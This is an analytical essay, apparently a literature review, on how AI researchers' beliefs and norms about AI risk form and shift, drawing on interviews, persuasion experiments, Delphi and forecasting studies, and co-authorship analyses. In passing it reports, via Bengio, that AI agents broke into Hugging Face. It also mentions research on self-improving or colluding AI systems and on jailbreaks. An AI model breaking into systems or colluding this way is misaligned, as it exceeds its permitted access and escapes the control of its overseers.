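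Bengio has kept revising his views. In early 2026 he told Fortune that his confidence in humanity's future had risen by a wide margin, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*. He said this was because his work at LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to develop safer AI, had convinced him that people can build systems without hidden goals. By September he was warning that humanity was losing control of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Later that year, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he said that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought before July, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also said that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier.

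These statements can be consistent, since someone can become both more hopeful that a technical solution exists and more afraid that companies won't wait for it. They also show that a person's public warnings can vary a lot within a year, so it's risky to sum up his views from one interview.

### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. He left so that he could speak freely, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. But in 2025 he told the Financial Times that retirement and a new freedom to speak had more to do with it than fear of punishment, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025). Retirement is a plausible reason, since he was in his mid-seventies when he left. Resignations from AI companies may be an imperfect measure of alarm, since even the most famous one had more than one cause.

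Journalists also tend to make such stories more dramatic. The BBC ran a headline in 2023 saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. The headline of The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’* says that Hinton regrets his life's work. In the article, he is sad that he spent his life on something so dangerous but does not regret his role. He says that he would make the same choices again and that others would have developed AI without him. That belief must make his position more comfortable, as Festinger would expect, but it may well be true.

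In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that humanity might have been better off never developing AI. He also said his gut feeling was that "we're still in control", according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. Two months earlier, Bengio had said we were losing control. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that Hinton doesn't call himself a doomer and wants an independent authority to approve AI models before release, much as regulators do with drugs.

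Both men have now made new commitments. Hinton says in a documentary that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it fully for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV. Bengio runs an organisation to which Canada and Germany awarded 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. If either man decided he had exaggerated the danger, he would find it harder to say so now than in 2023. Their repeated warnings therefore deserve less weight than their first change of mind, which went against their earlier commitments, though this is not evidence that they are wrong.

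LeCun thinks today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk to humanity, according to HotNews.ro. The journalist summarizes his view in one line and doesn't explain how he reached it or what might change it. The line is also only about today's systems, while Bengio and Hinton worry a good deal about future ones.

Still, the three make a useful comparison. They shared a prize for related work, so a lack of expertise can't easily explain why LeCun disagrees with the other two. All three had invested decades in neural networks, yet only two became alarmed. Their employers don't explain the difference either, since Hinton was at Google when he became worried and LeCun worked for Meta. They may have started with different beliefs about how far existing methods could go, so the same chatbot could have moved them to very different conclusions, as in the example of Ann and Ben.

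### Why frontier-lab staff and academics disagree

Twenty-five less prominent researchers were similarly split. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked them in August and September 2025 what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI designs better AI, which designs still better AI even faster, until people are no longer needed.

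Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make other dangers worse by speeding everything up and leaving governments less time to respond. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of these by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten more through referrals and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety fellowship programme. These are good ways to find people with developed opinions on the subject, but people who had never thought about it had little chance of being included. We therefore can't conclude that 80% of AI researchers agree.

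Of the 25 participants, seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and nine were academics. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements. The academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the difficulty of coming up with original ideas, and were more doubtful about explosive growth. The two groups still overlapped in their views of the risks. At most five participants left automated research out of the most serious risks, so at least four of the nine academics included it.

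The first explanation participants gave for the divide was expertise. A former lab researcher said that insiders had watched progress disprove one sceptical argument after another, while academics had seen less of that progress. Lab staff can also see models before the public does. However, academics have reason to remember AI's earlier failures, which company researchers may underrate when things are going well.

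Incentives affect researchers in both labs and academia. Sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. A doctoral student said that people in academia who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought that academics could lose funding for raising the subject, whereas his own company's leaders encouraged such discussions.

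These remarks describe something close to two different norms, because people expect their colleagues to approve or disapprove of what they say. But the remarks also express beliefs about other people, and the academics' fear of ridicule could be a case of pluralistic ignorance. ICML scheduled a workshop on self-improving AI for 2026, so the topic must have some respectability.

Finally, participants at the labs said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. If so, this selection could fill the labs with people who expect rapid progress, even if working there changes nobody's mind.

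Researchers could separate these explanations by following people as they change jobs. If expertise matters most, academics who join a lab should become more confident of rapid progress once they see its work, and should stay confident after they leave. If incentives matter most, their views should shift back when they no longer depend on the company. If selection matters most, they should have held the same views before they arrived. The four former lab employees had mixed opinions about how clear the path was, which gives some support to the incentives explanation. But four people is a very small sample, and doubters may have been more likely to leave.

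All three factors probably contribute, and selection seems the hardest to dismiss because people choose jobs partly based on their beliefs. In 2022, Gates found that academics and people in industry accepted both arguments at similar rates. However, that study's industry group included many kinds of company, so a divide between academia and frontier labs could already have existed.

Field did the thematic coding alone, and the team used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to classify participants' positions for the charts. How someone classifies an interview can change the results. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. In the chart on this question, only half of the 20 participants with a clear answer expected this, while others thought it would depend on the company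 or on governments.

### What dissent costs inside companies

Employees who can discuss a product openly with management may still be unable to stop it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. It calls these workers *ethics entrepreneurs* because they try to establish new practices without the authority to impose them. Like Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs, they depend on persuading others.

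The ethics workers often found it easy to persuade colleagues, and they described most product teams as agreeable. One doctoral student who had worked at several companies said that everyone was happy to help. But the companies were organised around launching products, and a recommendation that might delay a launch could be ignored. Managers rewarded measurable results, and it is hard to measure the harm that an ethics worker prevents. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that these workers needed to do their jobs.

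A company can publish ethical principles and employ people who believe in them without changing its products much. Ali and colleagues call this *decoupling*, a mismatch between an organisation's policies, daily practice and results. A survey of the product teams would have found plenty of support for ethics without revealing this mismatch.

Without support from management, workers who raised concerns took a considerable personal risk. Ali and colleagues found that the damage was worst for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics work is often meant to protect. An employee may therefore keep quiet even when she knows her colleagues agree with her, as Kuran suggests in his account of preference falsification.

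This is compatible with what Field and colleagues heard from lab researchers about open discussion. Those researchers discussed future dangers, often with their leaders' encouragement, while Ali's interviewees were trying to change products their employers wanted to release. Dissent is probably riskier when it threatens a deadline.

We can't estimate from this study how often companies punish people for speaking up. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy. Four participants refused to be recorded because they feared for their jobs. The people with the most to lose were probably the least likely to talk, but people with a grievance may have been unusually willing.

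## Experiments that tried to change researchers' minds

Bengio and Gates's interviewees could only report what they thought had changed their minds. A randomised experiment would give better evidence, but very few people have run one on AI researchers. Most of the other experiments had no comparison group, and several recruited mainly people outside AI research.

### Which introductions researchers like

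In 2022 Gates and Burns ran a pilot study with about 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published in 2021 at one of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR). Each researcher went through the same eight introductions to AI safety, which included articles and talks. They rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

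"More is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, was the clear favourite. A talk by Gates and an essay by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman came next. An essay by Ajeya Cotra ranked near the bottom, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about AI systems that seek power came last. In their comments, participants complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers.

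Gates and Burns pointed out that effective altruists tend to like the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith. People who already accept an argument may therefore be poor judges of which version will appeal to someone who doesn't. The ratings also give some support to Baum's proposals to choose respected messengers and to frame the message to suit the audience.

But nobody measured whether the participants' beliefs changed. A researcher might give an essay full marks because she already agreed with it, not because it persuaded her. The pieces also came in a fixed order, so one could be rated lower simply because it came late. Someone who has read five introductions to a subject will probably find the sixth less informative, however good it is. Gates and Burns could have dealt with this by shuffling the order for each participant.

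The style of these pieces is also hard to separate from their claims. One reader of the results noticed that the favourites emphasised the danger of extinction less than Cotra and Carlsmith did. Researchers may prefer technical writing, or they may prefer less alarming claims. A campaigner who chose the best-liked piece might find that readers agree with it but still see no reason to worry about extinction. To test this, one author could argue for the same claim twice, once using experiments and once using thought experiments, with each version going to half the readers.

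### Before and after a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measures how attendees' views changed. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of the Harvard physics department, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event.

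The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose further, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges of probability, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

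| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Most of these people were not AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers in any field. The ten "experts" were people who rated their own knowledge of the arguments as expert, whatever their occupation. Two of them lowered their estimates, but ten people are too few to support conclusions about experts in general.

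There was no comparison group either. Kestin and Soares calculate that the rise is thousands of times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if they were equally likely to move in either direction. That makes chance a poor explanation, but the audience may have felt that a higher number was expected after an hour with Soares. The survey was anonymous, which would have reduced this pressure but not removed it. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and anyone Soares had annoyed was presumably more likely to leave without filling in the second. Soares also has an interest in the result, as both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

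If the pattern in the table is real, one explanation is that people who know the subject well have become unwilling to change their minds. Another is that they had already considered these arguments, so hearing them again gave them no new evidence. Both explanations predict the same response to familiar arguments, but different responses to new ones.

### Showing experts one another's reasons

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. They saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous explanations. Some were AI researchers, and others were policy advisers or governance specialists.

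This procedure could have produced an excellent record of how experts respond to each other's reasons, but the main paper doesn't report how far people's judgments moved between rounds. Somebody could work this out from the data the team published, but the result would be hard to interpret. Later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which made keeping an opinion easier than changing it, and 58 of the 272 experts had dropped out by the end.

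The experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The organisers suggest that *adversarial collaboration* might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method couldn't. In this method, people who disagree work together to find out why, and ideally agree in advance on what would show who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this on AI risk, with disappointing results.

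### Long arguments between experts and forecasters

In the summer of 2022, researchers connected with the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paired specialists in AI and other threats to humanity with *superforecasters*, generalists who have a record of accurately predicting near-term world events. The specialists gave much higher odds of disaster than the superforecasters did.

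Both groups thought a disaster in the next few years was very unlikely. According to the Delphi study, forecasts from the Institute's work put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, with catastrophe defined as about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. With probabilities this low, the disagreement is very hard to resolve by waiting. Suppose one theory of AI implies a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another implies 0.01%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.9965 divided by 0.9999, or about 0.997. Someone who had considered the two theories equally plausible would lower their probability for the more alarming one from 50% to 49.9%.

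In April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a follow-up to find out what was driving the disagreement about the danger AI poses over the next century. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22 participants as domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed on this question. They spent many hours reading new material and discussing it with people who held the opposite view, but neither side moved far. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), mentions the "limits" of the method.

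The disagreement doesn't seem to have arisen because one side had missed something. If it had, many hours of argument should have persuaded the sceptics or reassured the worried experts. This weakens Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, at least as an explanation of these sceptics' views.

The result is more striking in one respect because the Institute chose participants whose estimates were far apart. With a group chosen this way, some estimates will be partly due to chance and will move towards the middle when the same people answer again, so a little convergence was likely even without discussion.

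On the other hand, people who will spend weeks arguing about AI risk have usually thought about it before. A typical conference author hasn't, and may have much weaker opinions. The generalist forecasters were not AI researchers. A forecaster who has done well by assuming that dramatic things rarely happen has a good reason to keep assuming it, and an AI researcher without that record might respond differently to the same arguments. With 22 people and no comparison group, the study can show that long discussion doesn't reliably produce agreement, but not how many researchers a campaigner would persuade in an afternoon's conversation.

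The two sides were closer on some questions than their estimates for this century suggest. Even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which accompanied an interview with Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director. At least some of the disagreement is therefore about when a catastrophe could happen, and arguing about whether advanced AI could be dangerous won't do much to resolve it. Bengio was in a similar position to these sceptics when he read Russell's book.

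Adversarial collaborations in other fields also seldom end with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars thought the experience had changed their own beliefs or their adversary's. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group thought the work had shown where each side's theory held. Scholars who can run an experiment together have an advantage over people who argue about the year 2100, because they can get a result that bears on their disagreement.

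### A randomised test of four readings

Field's study is the closest to an experiment that would settle whether written arguments persuade AI researchers. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four short texts assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Of the 111 participants, 87 reached the final part.

Three of the texts were warnings. One was an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which summarises the alignment problem. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes very rapid progress in the near future. The third was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The remaining group read a *Wired* article about preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention human-level AI or extinction. Field included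 this group to see how much people's answers changed without an argument about either.

After reading, participants were slightly more inclined to say that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks and slightly less inclined to say that people overstate them, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Field thinks people may be defensive about their beliefs. He also thinks the result supports his claim that experts hold two robust and distinct views of AI.

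To judge this, we need to know how large an effect the experiment could have detected. Suppose two groups of n people each answer one question, and their true averages differ by d standard deviations. An experimenter who uses the usual 5% threshold for significance and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Field had about 22 people per group, so d has to be about 0.84. On the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, ratings had a standard deviation of 1.19, which makes 0.84 standard deviations a full point on a five-point scale. It would be as if every reader of Russell had moved one step, say from "agree" to "neutral", while the readers of *Wired* stayed where they were. Hardly any five-minute text does that to anyone.

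A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would be more realistic and still impressive. It would mean that about 36 in every 100 readers moved one step. Field would have needed about 175 people in each group, or 700 in total, to detect it.

Asking everyone the same questions before and after makes the results more precise. Most of the variation in people's ratings comes from opinions they already held, and measuring each person's change removes much of it. The gain depends on r, the correlation between the first and second ratings, because the standard deviation of the changes is √(2(1 − r)) times that of the ratings. If r is 0.5 there is no gain, but people who answer the same question twice within a few minutes will usually be far more consistent. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8.

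| Comparison | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection, in standard deviations | In points on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, ratings after reading only | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, change in each person's rating | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| All 87 people, before and after, with no comparison group | 0.19 | 0.2 |

The experiment could therefore have detected a modest shift across the whole sample, and the absence of one is some evidence that short readings don't move researchers much on average. But such a shift would have included people who read the *Wired* article, so Field couldn't have attributed it to the arguments. To do that, he needed to compare groups, and even using the changes, he would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. He also couldn't have told whether Russell is more persuasive than Aschenbrenner,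 although participants rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible of the four.

A null result can also have causes other than stubbornness. About 77% of participants already agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left little room for more agreement. Some had presumably seen the arguments before. Others gave reasons for rejecting what they read. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, saying that by the same logic transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows. A scientist who finds an argument weak and keeps her opinion isn't being stubborn. To show stubbornness, an experiment would have to present evidence that should change a reasonable person's mind and find that participants kept their opinions anyway.

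Repeating the questions may also have suppressed some change, because people remember what they ticked a few minutes earlier and like to seem consistent. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to answers they had written on a pad nobody else would see. Field could have tested for this by asking only half his participants for their opinions beforehand and checking whether the two halves ended up with different opinions. Also, 24 people didn't reach the end, and if some of them stopped because they disliked the text they got, the groups were no longer comparable.

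A large enough experiment is feasible. Field emailed 1,090 people and 87 finished, so at the same rate he would have needed nearly 9,000 invitations for a sample of 700. AI Impacts sent more than twice that many for each of its 2023 and 2024 surveys. If Field used changes in ratings and the correlation really is 0.8, about 70 people per group would be enough, which would take about 3,500 invitations.

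### Support that depends on safeguards

Dreksler and colleagues ran another randomised experiment, with much larger groups, and found a much larger effect. It came near the end of their May 2024 survey of AI researchers, after questions about when AI systems might have subjective experiences. They described a project that might produce a sentient AI system, and told some researchers that safeguards and norms were in place to deal with this possibility and others that there were none. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 to 2.

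Average support was 0.54 among the 153 researchers who heard that there were safeguards and −0.60 among the 164 who heard that there were none. The difference of 1.14 points is about one standard deviation, too large to be plausibly due to chance in groups of this size. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard about safeguards would be more supportive about three times out of four.

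The average for all 479 respondents was 0.14, which implies that the remaining 162, the control group, averaged about 0.52, almost the same as the group that heard about safeguards. Promising safeguards therefore had almost no effect, while ruling them out turned mild support into mild opposition. Researchers probably assume that a project like this will take sensible precautions unless someone tells them otherwise.

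This fits the rest of the survey. Only 17% of the researchers agreed that developers should never build AI systems with subjective experience, and 66% opposed a government ban, but 68% thought developers should start putting safeguards in place immediately. Most of them seem to object to building such systems carelessly rather than to building them at all. If that holds for other kinds of AI research, a critic who shows that a particular project lacks safeguards may persuade more researchers than one who wants the whole line of work to stop.

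However, Dreksler and colleagues changed the facts of an imaginary case, whereas Field tried to change what people believe about the real world. Survey respondents have no reason to doubt that a made-up project lacks safeguards, but someone who hears the same about her own employer may think of precautions that the critic has overlooked. She may also have something to lose by agreeing, while the researchers in the survey could oppose the project without losing anything.

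They may also have found it easy to change their answers because their opinions were not yet firm. Dreksler and colleagues warn that many people have given little thought to subjective experience in AI, so their opinions on it may be unstable. Few AI researchers have built a career on the subject or taken a public position on it. Many more have done so on how dangerous AI is, and changing their minds about that may mean going back on something they have already said.

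## Evidence from papers, citations and online debate

Researchers also leave evidence of their norms when they explain in their papers why their work matters, choose co-authors, and argue with one another on forums. Studying these records avoids the problems of low response rates and polite answers from interviewees. But authors write papers to get them published, so what they write may differ from what they think.

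### What authors praise in their own work

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting every quality that its authors presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper explained its connection to a societal need and how fully it discussed possible harm.

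| What the authors did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Presented performance as a merit | 96% |
| Presented generalisation as a merit | 89% |
| Presented efficiency as a merit | 84% |
| Presented novelty as a merit | 77% |
| Mentioned a need of society | 32% |
| Gave at least some justification for the link to that need | 15% |
| Mentioned possible harm | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only one of the two that mentioned harm went on to discuss it.

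Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed on the values 87% of the time, but scored only 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. They scored higher on the links to society (0.60) and the discussion of harm (0.79), so the findings on those two topics are more reliable than the labels on individual sentences.

These results are dated, since the newest papers studied are from 2019, the year before NeurIPS first asked authors for a statement of broader impact. The closest thing to a later replication, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), covers more of computer science but analyses only abstracts, so it may miss discussions of possible harm, which often come near the end of a paper. It also labels values automatically. Birhane and colleagues had tried this and found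 that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed subtler ones.

The sample isn't typical of the field either. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers because other researchers imitate them. A general-purpose method can get thousands of citations because it has many uses, and its inventors may have less to say about any particular social need than someone who builds a tool for hospitals.

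They also point out that authors write conference papers to win the approval of reviewers, who come from the same community. The 96% for performance therefore reflects what authors thought reviewers wanted to read. This is a normative expectation, so the papers are better evidence about norms than about anyone's personal values.

The difference matters for the 98% who did not mention harm. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences. Most wanted safety to have higher priority and supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication. Some of the 98% may have cared about harm but left it out because they expected reviewers to think it a waste of limited space. If most reviewers would have welcomed the discussion, this was pluralistic ignorance. Alternatively, they may have seen nothing harmful in work such as a faster algorithm.

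Peer reviews would help to distinguish these explanations by showing which omissions the community punishes. ICLR publishes its reviews, so someone could count how often referees criticise a paper for missing a comparison with rival methods and how often for ignoring possible harm.

### How benchmark scores became the test of progress

Authors usually demonstrate performance with a benchmark, which is a standard task and dataset for comparing systems' scores. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) explains how benchmarking became the accepted way to judge work in AI. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, searched archives and analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018.

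From the 1960s to the 1980s, AI's main funder was DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. It gave a small elite at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University millions of dollars with few conditions. These researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no agreed way to tell whose approach worked better. DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work themselves. According to a DARPA-commissioned history, the researchers also kept a "code of silence" about one another's failures in front of the managers, who had to go by how nervous a speaker looked and whether the audience was paying attention.

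John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called for more rigorous evaluation in 1984. Soon afterwards, commercial systems that reasoned from hand-written rules performed worse than advertised, and much of the funding disappeared. DARPA then began funding progress on narrow tasks such as machine translation, measured by predictive accuracy on example data. Researchers no longer had to agree on what intelligence was, and a newcomer could show that her method worked without first winning over the leader of a rival school.

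Benchmarking shows that what Baum calls an extrinsic measure can become a norm. A funder first imposed it, but researchers still judged one another by benchmark scores decades later, when technology companies had begun to replace the government as the main outside influence on the field. It probably helped that researchers wanted a clear way to show that they had succeeded, and benchmarks gave them one.

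Koch and Peterson think this made the field less varied. They argue, in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), that if only record accuracy leads to prestigious publications, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods. After about 2014, researchers largely abandoned approaches such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines in favour of deep learning, whose accuracy they could raise with more data and computing power. An earlier study by Koch and others, summarised in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), found that research was also concentrating on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that people mistake this way of evaluating AI for a neutral one, as one would expect of a norm so old that people no longer discuss it.

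But researchers may have abandoned the other approaches because deep learning worked better. A count of papers would show the same decline whether they switched out of conviction or to please reviewers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep-learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking, and says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Bicchieri's test is whether a researcher would keep reporting scores if reviewers no longer cared. Many would, because scores are informative. The norm explains why researchers use a benchmark even when they think it is a poor measure.

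### Who writes with whom

Norms depend on what people believe about their reference network, and a researcher's co-authors are an important part of that network. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. These two fields overlap heavily with the two factions that Baum wanted to reconcile.

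Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that weren't mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored authors by combining the scores of their papers. For the analysis of collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers.

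Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors on the same side. They describe these authors as "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics, but this can't be right. By their rules, an author is purely on one side only if none of her papers contains a term from the other side's list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, so the figure for such authors would have to be 100%. About 51% of authors were mixed, and Roytburg and Miller seem to have put them on whichever side they leaned towards.

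The other published figures fit this reading. Among collaborations involving a safety author, 73.5% were with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. This implies about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, so 83.1% of all collaborations (491 of 591) were between authors on the same side. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to side, that share would have been about 51%, so the separation looks substantial.

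However, some of this result comes from the method. Suppose two people have written two papers each, including one they wrote together. If the joint paper is about safety, it moves both of their scores towards safety, making them more likely to end up on the same side. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also removes this effect, so they can't use the check to measure its size. They could avoid the problem by labelling the two authors in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

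Sorting papers by their vocabulary is also difficult because people disagree about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Most AI ethics research would then count as safety research too. They argue that safety researchers often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition. Roytburg and Miller count "explainability" as a safety term, but ethics researchers also use it, so some of their mixed authors may be ethics researchers who used that word.

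Roytburg and Miller also claim that the connection between the two communities depends on a few people. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people.

| Authors with the most connections | Share of chains between the two sides | Share after shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
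| Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The third column makes the claim much weaker. When the labels were assigned at random, nearly as many of the chains still ran through the same small group. Well-connected people link almost everybody in a network like this, including members of the same side. If they left, collaboration would suffer in general, not only between safety and ethics.

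The distances between authors are also less dramatic than the paper's title suggests. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of two ethics authors. Ethics authors were thus slightly harder to connect to one another than to safety authors, which suggests that their community is scattered more than closed.

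Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers misses many of the safety researchers who publish mainly online. If these people collaborate even less with ethics researchers, the two groups are more separate than the study suggests. On the other hand, people can learn from colleagues they never write with. The study did not use citations, which are hard to interpret because an author may cite a paper to attack it, so it can't show whether safety and ethics researchers read each other's work.

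Even a moderate separation would affect how norms spread. Ethics researchers who wanted to change the habits of safety researchers would meet them much less often than Centola's confederates met the other participants, and each side could easily misjudge what the other thinks.

### Problems that both sides study

Researchers who rarely write together may still be working on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. They drew up lists of risks and remedies, and one of them assigned each paper up to three categories from each list after reading its title and abstract.

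They found some subjects almost entirely on one side. Ethics researchers wrote about environmental inequity, software that manages workers, and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions. Safety researchers wrote about AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other, and about outsiders who tamper with a system's reward signals. But they also found a good deal of overlap:

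| Shared problem | Main interest of ethics researchers | Main interest of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a system does | Giving people explanations they can use | Understanding, monitoring and controlling the model |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fairness | Robustness, misuse and loss of control |
| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Secrecy about training data | Where the data came from, including illegal or abusive content | What the model can do, and what it has memorised |
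| Data that change after training | Unfair results | Worse performance |

Both groups also study malicious use, such as "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Researchers can work on the same problem without sharing norms. For example, two people who study jailbreaking may disagree about whether anyone should release a model that is vulnerable to it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the two communities can attend the same meetings and still talk past each other, and that people who divide the work neatly between them may miss problems that fall in the middle. They recommend joint work on shared problems partly because people can do it without first settling their moral disagreements.

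Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their ethics and safety papers from different kinds of source, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the two. The ethics papers are the complete output of two conferences, while most of the safety papers come from selected organisations and individuals, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, so the comparison is partly between conferences and companies. They also left out blog posts, where safety researchers discuss much of their newest work.

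They also found that the two groups' texts are becoming more alike, mostly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. This might mean that safety researchers are taking up ethics researchers' concerns. But as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, it might also mean that both groups now write with help from the same chatbots.

### The culture of AI safety

Co-authorship data can't show how someone becomes a safety researcher. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities that they think hold the AI safety community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They call it an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

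They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of highly capable AI) and starts following the forums. She decides to work on AI risk, gets a job building language models at a technology company, and reads research on the same forums in her spare time. At each step she meets people who think the subject is important, so she can easily see what they do and what they think she should do. Money helped the community grow, notably grants that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation made in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

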